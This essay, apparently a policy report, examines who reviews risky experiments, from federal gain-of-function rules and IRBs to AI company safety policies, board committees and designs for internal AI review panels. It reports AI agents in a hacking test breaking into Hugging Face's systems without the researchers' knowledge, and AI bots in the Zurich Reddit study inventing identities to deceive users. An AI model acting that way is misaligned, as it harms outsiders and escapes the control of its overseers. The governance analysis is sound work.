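An executive order of May 2025 told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, broadly meaning research that makes a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread. That June, NIH issued instructions for terminating or suspending such projects, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025). *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026), dated 20 July 2026, replaces the 2024 policy and bans federal funding for seven kinds of dangerous research. Simon Wain-Hobson, who writes for the advocacy group Biosafety Now, concluded in *New USG policy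 for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) that the ban covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

Researchers must declare in writing whether their work might be dangerous. For borderline proposals, a single new federal review body will make a recommendation, and the funding agency will decide. The review body may also check up to a quarter of the declarations that the work is not dangerous, which could catch some of the studies that earlier reviewers never saw.

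Each institution that proposes or supports borderline research must also have a review committee of at least five people with expertise in the life sciences. The policy encourages institutions to add local community members but, unlike the Common Rule for IRBs, does not require a nonscientist. Members may not have a conflict of interest, but the committee assesses risks and benefits together with the researcher, and the federal reviewers rely on that assessment. This gives the researcher some of the influence that Green had in Auckland.

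| Measure | Who decides | Are reviewers named? | Is dissent published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 dual-use policy | Funding agency | No known requirement | No known requirement |
| 2014 funding pause | White House; agency heads can make exceptions | No review panel | No review panel |
| 2017 framework | Department can refuse; funding agency decides after approval | No known requirement | No known requirement |
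| 2024 policy | Funding agency, after high-level review | No known requirement | No known requirement |
| May 2025 order | President orders suspension; agencies identify projects | No review panel | No review panel |
| July 2026 policy | Funding agency, after the new body's recommendation | Body must provide names, but not explicitly to the public | No requirement |

The new body must publish a yearly report on its recommendations, leaving out sensitive information. It could include the minority's reasons, as the NSABB did, or report a 10–9 recommendation in the same way as a unanimous one. Local committees may become more open. In its draft biosafety policy of August 2026, NIH proposed that institutions post their biosafety committees' current membership online and use a standard template for minutes. The public comment period closed on 19 October.

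Some scientists who favour tighter rules fear that the July policy's vague wording will make it less clear what the government will fund, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports a different objection, that the limits could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. A ban has an advantage over review because panel members cannot persuade themselves to approve an experiment that the government will not fund. But a ban also stops the occasional study that would have been worth the risk, and someone still has to decide which research the ban covers.

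The review body was due by 18 October and the detailed guidance by 17 November. NIH does not seem to have announced either by then. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that projects the agency had already flagged would stay paused until its own requirements were ready.

All these policies depend on federal money. The law firm Jones Day (2026) noted in November that officials had yet to explore further action on privately funded research, and that a complete ban would need legislation. A company that takes no federal research money can begin such an experiment without review by the new body, although separate federal rules on handling the most dangerous pathogens may apply.

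## Who reviews risky AI experiments now?

Like privately funded virus laboratories, AI companies can usually start a risky experiment, such as testing whether a model can break into computers, without asking an ethics review board for approval. Their own staff and directors decide whether to go ahead. Outside experts sometimes test the finished model, but few have a say in how the company runs its experiments.

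### Why most AI experiments never reach an IRB

The Common Rule usually doesn't cover experiments funded by the company that runs them. Even with federal funding, few AI experiments would need IRB review, because the rule only covers research on human subjects. The eCFR text defines a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains information through "intervention or interaction", or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses.

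When a company tests whether a model can find weaknesses in software, it collects information about the model. If the model attacks a real hospital's computers during the test, the patients may suffer, but they are not human subjects because nobody is studying them.

Whether an experiment on AI persuasion has human subjects can depend on its method. OpenAI used downloaded posts from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions, to test how persuasive its models were, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The company did not interact with the people who wrote the posts, so the test probably had no human subjects.

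*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by contrast, reports three online experiments in which people talked with language models. A University of Oxford committee, an MIT committee and a board at the UK AI Security Institute approved the research, and all participants gave informed consent. Both projects could help somebody build a more manipulative chatbot, but only this one put participants at risk during the research.

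Under section 46.111, an IRB that did review such a study should still not consider the long-range effects of applying the findings. It could consider whether a chatbot might upset the participants, but not whether a government might later use the findings for propaganda. There is a reasonable case for this restriction, because almost any discovery can be misused, and a board that could refuse a study over its possible political effects would have a great deal of power over what people may learn.

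The restriction covers only harm from applying a study's results. Section 46.111 doesn't tell IRBs to ignore harm from the experiment itself, such as damage an AI agent does to a stranger's computer while researchers are testing it. Such an experiment falls outside IRB review because it has no human subjects.

SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) deals with people who are not subjects of a study but could be harmed by it, such as a relative whom a vaccine trial participant might infect. The committee found that the federal rules hardly mention these people, though many IRBs consider them anyway. It recommended that IRBs try to reduce any risk to them that is more than minimal, considering how likely, serious and foreseeable the harm is and how directly the research would cause it. As a precedent, it cited the government's reparations to the infected partners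 and children of the men in the Tuskegee study.

This advice does not bind IRBs, and it only helps if a study is already under review for some other reason. SACHRP also recommended that IRBs rely on more expert bodies where they exist. That would make sense for AI, because a hospital's IRB probably could not judge whether a test environment is secure. But the expert body at an AI company is normally made up of people the company has hired or appointed.

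### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used AI to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView without telling them. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) counted 1,532 comments in 1,515 discussions. The AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. To personalise some comments, the researchers had other AI models guess people's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

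An ethics committee had seen the plan. A researcher employed at the university presented it to the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences' committee in April 2024, as Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports. It was one of four studies in the submission and the only one that used AI bots. The committee called it "exceptionally challenging". According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the committee advised the researchers to do the following:

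- justify their approach better;
- inform the participants as much as possible;
- comply fully with the platform's rules.

The researchers broke the forum's rule against AI-generated comments and did not tell people they were in an experiment. They said disclosure would have made the study impossible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. They also said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it. They contacted the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment ended, and the moderators told users in April.

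404 Media found a prompt in which the researchers falsely told the profiling model that the users had "provided informed consent" and said it need not worry about ethics or privacy. This undermines the idea that the researchers had simply weighed the committee's advice and come to a different conclusion.

### Would a stronger committee have stopped it?

The Zurich committee spotted the main problems but, unlike an IRB, could not make the researchers fix them. The university said the committee's assessments were recommendations and "not legally binding".

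Swiss law requires approval from a regional ethics commission for research on diseases or on the human body. The Reddit study apparently fell outside this law. The University of Zurich's *UZH Policy on the Ethical Review of Research Projects Involving Human Subjects* (2018) provides for review by a faculty committee in such cases, mainly because funders and journals often ask for it. The policy lists experiments on deceived or unaware participants among those that could cause harm, so the university had foreseen this type of study seven years before the scandal. But it left researchers responsible for arranging the review.

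A faculty committee normally needs at least five members with expertise in different fields of research. One must come from another faculty or from outside the university, so a historian could fill this seat on a committee of psychologists. The policy doesn't require a lay member. A lay member might have argued harder for the participants' interests, but the committee's advice still would not have been binding.

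The committee did have some leverage. The policy allows for a "negative ruling", after which the researcher can submit a new design. A refusal might not have stopped the experiment, but it would have burdened the researchers much more than advice alone did, because the results would have been harder to publish in a journal that requires ethical approval.

In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, said a committee can sometimes waive consent if the risks are minimal, no other method would answer the question, and the knowledge is worth it. The researchers must tell people afterwards and let them withdraw their data. She would have looked for these conditions and also required the moderators' permission, just as a researcher would ask a school before running an experiment there.

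Hurst admitted that she might not have predicted that the AI would pose as a trauma therapist or a victim of abuse. But the committee could have asked for sample comments. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of the posted comments included a first-person claim to an identity or experience, such as a profession. If a pilot had produced such claims at the same rate, a random sample of ten comments would have had a 99.6% chance of including at least one. Most of these claims would have been much milder than a claim to be a rape victim, but even one would have shown the committee that the AI was making up identities or experiences.

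The researchers have a serious argument. People may respond differently if they know they are talking to an AI, and society has an interest in finding out how easily covert bots can change opinions. Horizons reports that the researchers found their AI three to six times as successful as humans. The forum's users had also invited strangers to argue with them. But they had not agreed to let strangers profile them or deceive them about who was arguing, and the moderators had helped with other studies when researchers asked first. The researchers could have lost this study if the moderators had refused, but that is a normal risk of asking for permission.

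### What Zurich changed

At first the university defended the project. The faculty's ethics commission gave the principal investigator a formal warning, but told the moderators that the risks were "minimal" and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Reddit's chief lawyer then threatened legal action. The researchers apologised and decided not to publish.

The ethics committee said it would adopt a stricter review process and consult online communities before experiments on their platforms. The consultation would deal with the lack of permission from the moderators. However, the university's announcement included no plan to make the committee's advice binding.

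It is also unclear who was responsible for the study. The university said that the lead researcher left in September 2024 and started the experiment afterwards, and that none of its researchers or students were involved during the experiment. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that she did not know whether to investigate the university or individuals. A university can discipline its employees for ignoring an ethics committee, but it can do little about someone who gets the committee's opinion and then leaves.

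### What do AI companies' policies cover?

The closest thing to a protocol review at most large AI companies is a frontier safety policy, a published set of rules for testing powerful models and controlling their dangers. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

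| Element of the policy | Companies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Accountability, such as oversight by a board or third party | 12 |
| Conditions for halting plans to release a model | 9 |
| When and how often to test models | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development of a model | 8 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all four elements in December 2025. Some of their policies have since changed. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

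Frontier safety policies mostly set precautions according to what a model can do, whereas an IRB examines the plan for a particular study. Under the version of OpenAI's policy that METR compared, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release and suitable security during development. A model with "Critical" capability, which could create a new kind of severe threat, needs safeguards against that threat even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

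This approach makes sense when the main danger is that somebody will misuse or steal the model. It is less suitable when the experiment itself is dangerous, because a fairly weak model with internet access and instructions to attack something may do more damage than a stronger one on an isolated computer. The company needs someone to check the experiment's plan as well as the model's test scores.

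### Who appoints the reviewers?

At OpenAI, a group of staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence about dangerous capabilities. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) examined the rules for this group as they stood in October 2024. After consulting the board, the chief executive appointed the group's members and chair, who served for a year. The rules did not protect them from dismissal. The group made recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership made the decisions, and the board could overrule them.

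Caputo worried mainly that the board depended on this group for its information. If the staff testing a model found a danger but the advisory group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. The board's power to overrule the chief executive would then be of little use, because the directors might never hear of the danger. The Tuskegee advisers had a similar problem.

OpenAI has since revised the policy, and by December 2025 the advisory group also approved the company's "threat models", its descriptions of how a model could cause severe harm. This gives the group some influence over which dangers the company looks for, but approving a threat model is different from approving an experiment.

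Anthropic gave more of the decision to named individuals. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it replaced in February 2026, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. Staff could anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy to that officer. Anonymity could protect a worried employee, but an experiment can be too risky without breaching any policy. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company and whose power over it was due to grow. The trust is better placed than an employee to resist commercial pressure, but it is far removed from daily decisions about which experiments to run.

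Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council, could review and approve the company's response when a model neared a dangerous level of ability. A council can gather more viewpoints than one officer can. But its members may all work for Google, and the framework had no equivalent of the Common Rule's requirement that a nonscientist be present at every vote.

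None of the three companies appears to publish vote counts or summaries of disputes from its internal reviews. A company may have good reasons to keep details secret, such as to avoid telling criminals what its models can do. It could still publish a vote count and a general account of the minority's reasons, as the NSABB did after hearing a classified briefing.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

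OpenAI also has a review body at board level. In May 2024, the company announced that its board had formed a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). One of the committee's first members was Sam Altman, the chief executive, so he was helping to review decisions that he had made or would have to carry out.

Altman left the committee in September 2024. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes the new version as an independent board committee responsible for safety measures in model development and deployment. Its chairman is Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee could now supervise safety evaluations and delay a launch until the company had addressed the committee's concerns.

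This was an improvement, because a committee that can delay a launch doesn't have to persuade the chief executive first. But the committee is "independent" only in a limited sense. Its members are directors of the organisation whose work they review, so the review is still internal. Its clearest power is over launches. The Ukrainian-language article *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model. Overseeing development could in principle include stopping a training run or a test, but the announcements give no example of this.

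A board's legal power may not be enough to stop a risky experiment. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. That outcome could make directors more reluctant to block an experiment, although the dispute was not about approving one.

### A sceptic joins the committee

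In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the committee and the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI. The foundation said he would strengthen the committee's work. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, and he later founded the Alignment Research Center.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a "meaningful risk" of catastrophically and irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He added that his joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular.

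Probably few review boards have appointed a member so openly worried about the work. He also has the technical knowledge to question what the staff tell him, which a lay member would find harder. However, he used to work at OpenAI, so he doesn't bring the perspective of an outsider who has no stake in AI research but would have to live with the results.

How much difference he makes will depend on the other members. The experiments on conformity suggest that if one of them shares some of his doubts, both will find it easier to speak. If nobody shares them, the others can outvote him. He is also a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's commercial company, according to Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. He can hear that board's discussions and raise objections.

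OpenAI had also hired a new head of preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, earlier in the year. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reported that he came from Anthropic and had written of "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm". He is closer to the daily work than Christiano, so he can probably learn of a dangerous test sooner. But as an employee, he would have more to lose in a dispute with Altman.

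### When a test harmed outsiders

Christiano joined soon after a series of incidents in which OpenAI's agents got into outside computer systems without its researchers' knowledge. An agent is an AI system that can carry out a many-step task on its own. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, as it acknowledged in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

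It is unclear whether anyone outside the team running the test had to approve it beforehand. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had the final say on releases, but that power alone would not have covered the test, because OpenAI was testing the agents, not releasing them. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part, and an IRB would not normally have reviewed the test on its behalf.

Prior review might not have prevented the attack. If the researchers believed the agents were isolated, they would probably have told a review board so, and the board might have believed them. The reviewers would have needed their own security expert, or a rule that someone other than the researchers must check the isolation before the test starts. They could also have asked who would be watching the agents and who could shut them down, since neither question requires predicting exactly what will go wrong.

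The incident also shows why approval at the start is not enough. Under the Common Rule, an IRB that suspends a harmful study must report the suspension to the government. OpenAI itself decided to pause some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). This was a substantial step for a company racing its competitors, but OpenAI also decided when the pause would end.

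Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by 11 September, according to Сизов, so outsiders can't tell whether any committee member had warned about the tests or whether the committee asked for the pause. The committee may still have been active, since directors often keep such discussions private.

### Axon's board votes no

An earlier dispute at Axon, the American company that makes Taser stun guns, shows what can happen when a company's advisers have no power to block a project. In 2022 Axon asked its AI ethics board, made up of outside experts, about a limited trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers. The board voted 8–4 against the trial, but its members knew that Axon could go ahead anyway, so they also discussed what restrictions it would need.

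A gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, that May. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a plan to develop armed drones to stop school shootings. This was a much broader use than the police trial the board had opposed, and the board had not had a chance to review it properly. Nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project within days of announcing it.

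At least one of the nine members who resigned had not voted against the police trial, since only eight members had. Members who disagree about whether a project is worth trying can still agree that a company shouldn't ignore its own review process.

Smith had a serious purpose, since a drone that disabled a gunman might save lives. He could also point out that he had announced an idea for public debate and had not put any drones in schools. But neither point explains why he needed to announce the idea before his own board had considered it.

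The resignations appear to have achieved more than the vote did, because they were public and embarrassing. But each member can resign only once. After they leave, the company can replace them with people less likely to object, and the remaining members have fewer allies. Resignation also works best when outsiders already know about the project, because members who resigned over a secret experiment might be unable to explain why.

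### Who checks from outside?

AI companies let some outsiders test their models. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists METR, Apollo Research and Irregular among these testers. The testers look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking or a tendency to deceive. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside checks extended to how companies make decisions or whether they follow their own safety policies. The checks also largely left out the companies' internal use of models before release.

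An outside tester can therefore find that a model is good at hacking without learning how the company has been testing it. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days. If outsiders examine models only before release, a company can run many experiments between reviews. The testers may also need the company's goodwill to get access again, much as an independent IRB depends on its sponsors for business.

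Laws and official codes have begun to require more of AI companies. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large AI developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to define levels of risk, make someone responsible for assessing whether their risk management works, and report the results to the board or an equivalent body.

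Both make it harder for a company to quietly abandon its safety policy. But the company still writes the policy, and the European code lets it choose who makes the assessment. Neither requires an ethics review board to approve each risky experiment before it starts.

China's rules come closer to that. Its *Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial)* (2023) cover research that involves no human subjects but could endanger health, the environment or public order. An organisation that does ethically sensitive AI research must set up a review committee of at least seven people. The committee must include men and women, people from outside the organisation, and experts in the relevant technology and in fields such as ethics and law.

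At least five members must attend a meeting, with the different kinds of member represented, and two-thirds of those present must agree to a decision. A seven-member committee therefore needs at least four votes to approve a study. An American IRB of the same size can meet with four members and approve a study with three votes.

The Chinese rule gives dissenters more power because approval needs a two-thirds majority, so two of the five members at the smallest valid meeting can block it. The wider scope of the Chinese rules matters even more, because they could cover a test of hacking agents even if the researchers did not intend to involve other people. But the organisation doing the research appoints the committee, as most American universities do with their IRBs. If it picks outsiders who rarely object, a two-thirds majority will not be hard to reach.

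## Which safeguards for internal review of AI experiments does the evidence support?

AI companies will probably keep reviewing most of their own risky experiments, and they can choose how their review panels work. No study seems to have compared AI companies whose panels have a particular safeguard with those whose panels lack it, so the evidence has to come from medical boards, laboratory experiments on groups, and a few reviews of AI research, the best documented of which is at Stanford University.

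### The main designs

In *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), Schuett, Reuel and Carlier describe the choices a company faces when it sets up such a board. They mostly offer options rather than a single recommendation, but the options show how much power can depend on small rules. A company can require a majority of all members or only of those present. It can let its directors overrule the ethics board freely, or only by a majority as large as the ethics board's own. They warn that setting the quorum or required majority too high could bias a board towards inaction. For a panel that approves experiments, inaction means refusal, and a mistaken refusal is often safer than a mistaken approval.

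Jordan (2019), in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, proposed a committee modeled most closely on the biosafety committee. It would have at least seven members with expertise in AI, including at least one from outside the institution. It would sort AI systems into four risk groups, and a federal committee would also review the riskiest work. For example, researchers would need federal advice before releasing a self-replicating system into a loosely controlled network.

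Jordan exempted researchers who buy a commercial AI system to study it. That exemption has become harder to justify. According to Gomez and colleagues, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that state-sponsored attackers had used AI to do most of the work in a hacking campaign.

Gomez and colleagues proposed an internal audit team that reports to the company's directors. Auditors would check whether the company's controls work, including its model tests, computer security and decision-making. They would not approve individual experiments, but they could find out whether the review panel was doing its job. They would need to check more than the paperwork. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had documented its risks and incident procedures, but it had not fixed known weaknesses in its software.

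Another proposal would give AI systems some of the protections that IRBs give people, in case the systems have interests of their own. Reviewers might look for signs of distress, or ask whether researchers need to deceive a model. These protections could matter a great deal if AI systems can suffer, but they mainly protect the system in the experiment, not the people it might harm.

### What Stanford's review achieved

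Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, which began in 2020, has reviewed AI research. It covers risks to society, which an IRB mostly leaves out. Researchers who apply for certain AI grants must describe these risks and say how they will reduce them. They get no money until the review is finished, although the funding programme makes the final decision.

*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year of the Ethics and Society Review. At least two members of a faculty panel read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. Each member wrote comments and scored their concern from 1 to 5 before the panel met to discuss the most worrying proposals. The researchers received the first comments without the reviewers' names, which made it easier to criticise a colleague.

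The panel reviewed 41 proposals and eventually supported all of them. Before doing so, it asked the researchers on all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones to respond to its concerns. On 26 of the small projects, reviewers raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned.

Some of the changes were substantial. A team building AI tutors promised to design them for classrooms with a teacher present, after the panel asked whether the tutors would replace teachers. The panel asked another team, which was developing sensors to detect stress at work, for design features that would prevent misuse, but eventually accepted only a promise to explain the system's privacy protections in every paper.

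In the survey reported in *Ethics and society review*, 58% of the researchers who responded said the review had influenced their project's design (95% confidence interval 37% to 77%). Researchers from only 23 of the 35 small projects responded, and nobody had measured their attitudes beforehand. Some had chosen the grant programme partly because of the review. Four of the sixteen people interviewed could name a specific change they had made.

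This is fairly good evidence that a panel can raise new issues and get some researchers to change their plans. It is unknown whether the changes made anyone safer, and a panel that supports every proposal has not shown that it can stop a dangerous one. The review had covered more than 160 proposals by November 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Response NSF RFI Research Ethics* (2024), and its recommendations were still a selection criterion in Stanford HAI's *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants*.

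### Choosing the members

A project's leaders should not choose the people who review it. Field evidence supports this, though much of it comes from cases that went badly, such as Tuskegee and Auckland. Plous and Herzog provide more systematic evidence. They found that animal research committees favoured protocols from their own institutions.

The best argument against outsiders is that they know less about the company. Schuett and colleagues expected an external board to take longer to get information and understand how the company works. A company could keep some employees on the panel but have its directors appoint every member for a fixed term. Schuett and colleagues also thought nobody should be able to remove members for their decisions.

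Directors can still choose members badly. Google announced an outside advisory council on AI and closed it a week later, after staff petitioned over two of its appointments.

The main support for requiring an outsider in the quorum is an analogy with the Common Rule, which requires a nonscientist to be present. Recordings of IRB meetings show that community members raise questions about consent, but they don't show that having these members present changes verdicts. A company could also satisfy a quorum rule like this by appointing one agreeable outsider whom the other members can outvote.

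If a panel has several outsiders, the rule will rarely leave it without a quorum. Suppose a panel has seven members, needs four for a quorum, and each member has an 80% chance of attending. If only one member is an outsider, and that person must attend, 21% of meetings will lack a quorum. If three are outsiders and at least one of them must attend, fewer than 4% will.

### Getting honest judgements

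The case for asking members to write down their views before they talk comes mostly from Asch's conformity experiments and the laboratory studies of groups in which only one member knows certain facts. Stanford's panel shows that busy experts will do this, but Bernstein and colleagues did not compare the panel with one that skipped this step.

*Peer review*, a study of how scientists judge grant proposals, adds a little support. It cites earlier research in which most reviewers not assigned to a proposal gave it scores close to those of the assigned reviewers. The unassigned reviewers may have been following the people who had read the file, or they may have agreed with them independently.

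Written judgements could backfire if members who have already written "approve" defend that answer instead of listening. The form should therefore ask what worries them and what they still need to know, as well as how they would vote. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* suggests giving reviewers a list of considerations that proved crucial in earlier assessments. Such a list would help new members, though it could also lead everyone to concentrate on familiar risks and overlook new ones.

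Newham and Midjord's study of FDA advisory committees provides some field evidence for simultaneous voting. Simultaneous voting may change little if members have already heard each other's opinions, but it takes no extra time, so even weak evidence is enough to justify it.

A panel should also send minority opinions to the company's directors. The field evidence is the contrast between the Tuskegee summary, which left out Stollerman's moral argument, and the NSABB's published findings. Neither case shows that directors will act on a warning.

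Lawyers may object that a written warning could be used against the company in court, and panel members who know this may soften what they write. Dissenters should therefore write their own warnings and send them directly to the directors, unedited by executives. If they do this only when the panel approves an experiment over their objection, the directors should not get too many warnings to read.

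### Making objections count

A panel needs the power to block an experiment, or its members' independence may not matter. The evidence for this comes from only a few real cases, such as the University of Zurich's Reddit study and Axon's school drones.

Stanford's review has some leverage because it can hold up a grant. Bernstein and colleagues suggested that companies could similarly hold up other resources, such as new staff. For AI experiments, holding up access to computing power or the internet would probably work better, because the team cannot start without it. An employee outside the project could control that access and allow it only after the panel approves in writing.

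Giving a panel real power gives the company a reason to weaken it in other ways, such as appointing compliant members or deciding that most experiments don't need review. The federal reviewers of dangerous pathogen research could block proposals, but they saw only four in seven years. According to Schuett and colleagues, a company that broke a contract with an outside board might have to pay, but the board could not force it to obey.

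Jordan's federal committee would give the riskiest experiments a second review. She argues by analogy with genetic research, where until 2019 a national committee held public hearings on projects that raised special concerns. There is also a statistical argument for a second review. The strict board in the earlier example approves 20% of unsafe studies and 90% of safe ones. If two such boards must both approve a study, and their mistakes are independent, they approve 4% of unsafe studies and 81% of safe ones.

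In practice the two panels would probably make some of the same mistakes, and each might take less care because it expects the other to catch problems. Schuett and colleagues warned about a similar effect on a company's own teams.

The two panels may also disagree completely. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* considers what to do when independent assessors reach very different conclusions about the same risk. A company should decide in advance how to resolve such disagreements, and the simplest rule is that either panel can refuse approval. If the company can pick whichever opinion it prefers, a second review makes approval easier, as it does for a sponsor who shops for an IRB.

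Protection for objectors has the least evidence behind it, mainly Pesando's disputed departure from the cancer center in Seattle. Schuett and colleagues suggested that an ethics board could be a trusted contact for whistleblowers, but they thought this "could easily make things worse".

The hardest problem is that a company can punish employees without admitting it, for example by passing them over for promotion. Outsiders are easier to protect because they have less to lose. Axon paid its board members $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 and travel expenses for each meeting. Few of them probably depended on that money, which may have made it easier for nine of them to resign.

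### Testing the panel with planted protocols

The company's auditors could occasionally send the panel a made-up experiment with a serious flaw, to see whether the panel notices. GAO's fake-gel test is field evidence that this can reveal a careless board, but it doesn't show that boards improve when they know such tests might happen.

A company panel may review too few experiments for a test with planted protocols to be informative. If the panel catches all ten planted protocols, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. It would have to catch 30 in a row to lower that limit to about 10%. A panel that reviews 40 real experiments a year would soon notice 30 fake ones, and its members might resent the wasted time.

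Several companies could share a set of planted protocols, and an outside body could pool the results. Even a few tests would help detect gross failures. A panel that approves two of its first three dangerous protocols needs attention, however wide the confidence interval. Members should agree to the tests in advance, which would avoid most of the bitterness that followed the fake gel.

### Should approval be unanimous?

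Requiring a unanimous vote to approve an experiment lets one worried member stop it, but it may not be the safest rule. *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), by Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, uses a mathematical model of jury voting to show that juries can convict more innocent people under a unanimity rule than under a rule that requires fewer votes. Under a unanimity rule, a juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. A juror who has doubts may reason that, in that case, the others must have seen strong evidence of guilt, and so vote to convict as well. If several jurors reason like this, a unanimous verdict is based on less evidence than it seems to be.

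The same could happen on a review panel, with approval in place of conviction. Suppose a seven-member panel reviews experiments, half of which are unsafe. Each member's private impression of an experiment is right 80% of the time, independently of the other members' impressions. Each member wants to approve an experiment only if it is at least 90% likely to be safe.

If a member has a bad impression of an experiment but assumes that the other six will vote honestly, she should still approve it. Her vote matters only if all six others approve, and six good impressions against one bad one make the odds 1,024 to 1 that the experiment is safe. But if everyone reasons this way, the other six approvals no longer mean six good impressions. In the model's equilibrium, where no member can do better by voting differently, a member with a bad impression approves about 35% of the time.

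| Rule for a panel of seven | Unsafe experiments approved | Safe experiments approved |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, if everyone votes honestly | 0.001% | 21% |
| Unanimity, if everyone votes strategically | 0.58% | 38% |
| Five votes out of seven | 0.47% | 85% |

In this example, members have no reason to vote against their own impressions when five votes are enough for approval. Compared with a unanimity rule under which members vote strategically, the panel approves slightly fewer unsafe experiments and more than twice as many safe ones.

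The result applies only partly to real panels. In the model, members can't talk before they vote, and they all want the same level of safety. Real members can tell each other about their doubts, so they don't have to guess them from the votes. A panel can also ask for changes, so a doubtful member doesn't have to choose between approving and refusing. A sceptic who wants to be 99% sure won't be persuaded as easily as the members in the model.

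But members don't always share what they know, and a lone objector faces pressure to give in whether or not she reasons strategically. The result is another reason not to treat a unanimous vote as proof of safety. A unanimity rule also lets one mistaken member block a useful experiment, so requiring five votes out of seven seems a better compromise.

### A test of an agent on the live internet

Suppose a company wants to test how well a new AI agent performs long tasks on the live internet. The agent could break into a stranger's computer during the test. The company has a panel of four employees and three outsiders. The employees are two researchers from other projects, a security engineer, and a lawyer. The outsiders are a security specialist from a bank, a former manager of a hospital's computer systems, and a retired judge.

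Under simple majority rules, four members make a quorum, and three of those four can approve a test. The four employees could therefore meet without the outsiders, and three of them could approve the test even if the security engineer objected.

Requiring an outsider to be present ensures that at least one hears the plan, but three employees can still outvote her. If approval instead takes five votes from the full panel of seven, the four employees need at least one outsider's vote. Scheduling a meeting when the critics are away then doesn't make approval easier, because it still takes five votes.

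The table assumes again that each member has an 80% chance of attending.

| Rule | Fewest votes to approve | Outsiders who must agree | Opponents needed to block if all attend | Chance that enough members attend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of those present | 3 | 0 | 4 | 97% |
| The same, with an outsider present | 3 | 0 | 4 | 96% |
| Five of all seven | 5 | 1 | 3 | 85% |
| All seven | 7 | 3 | 1 | 21% |

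If the panel met once a week, it would wait nearly five weeks on average for a meeting that all seven members attended. At least five would usually attend the first meeting. Members could vote by email to save time, but they would lose the discussion.

The written judgements might matter more than the voting rule. Suppose the security engineer knows that nobody will be watching the agent overnight. He might not mention this after a confident presentation by the project's leader, but he probably would on a form with questions about who will monitor the agent and who can shut it down. If each member takes three hours to read the plan and fill in the form, the panel spends 21 hours in total, but the members can work at the same time, over perhaps two days.

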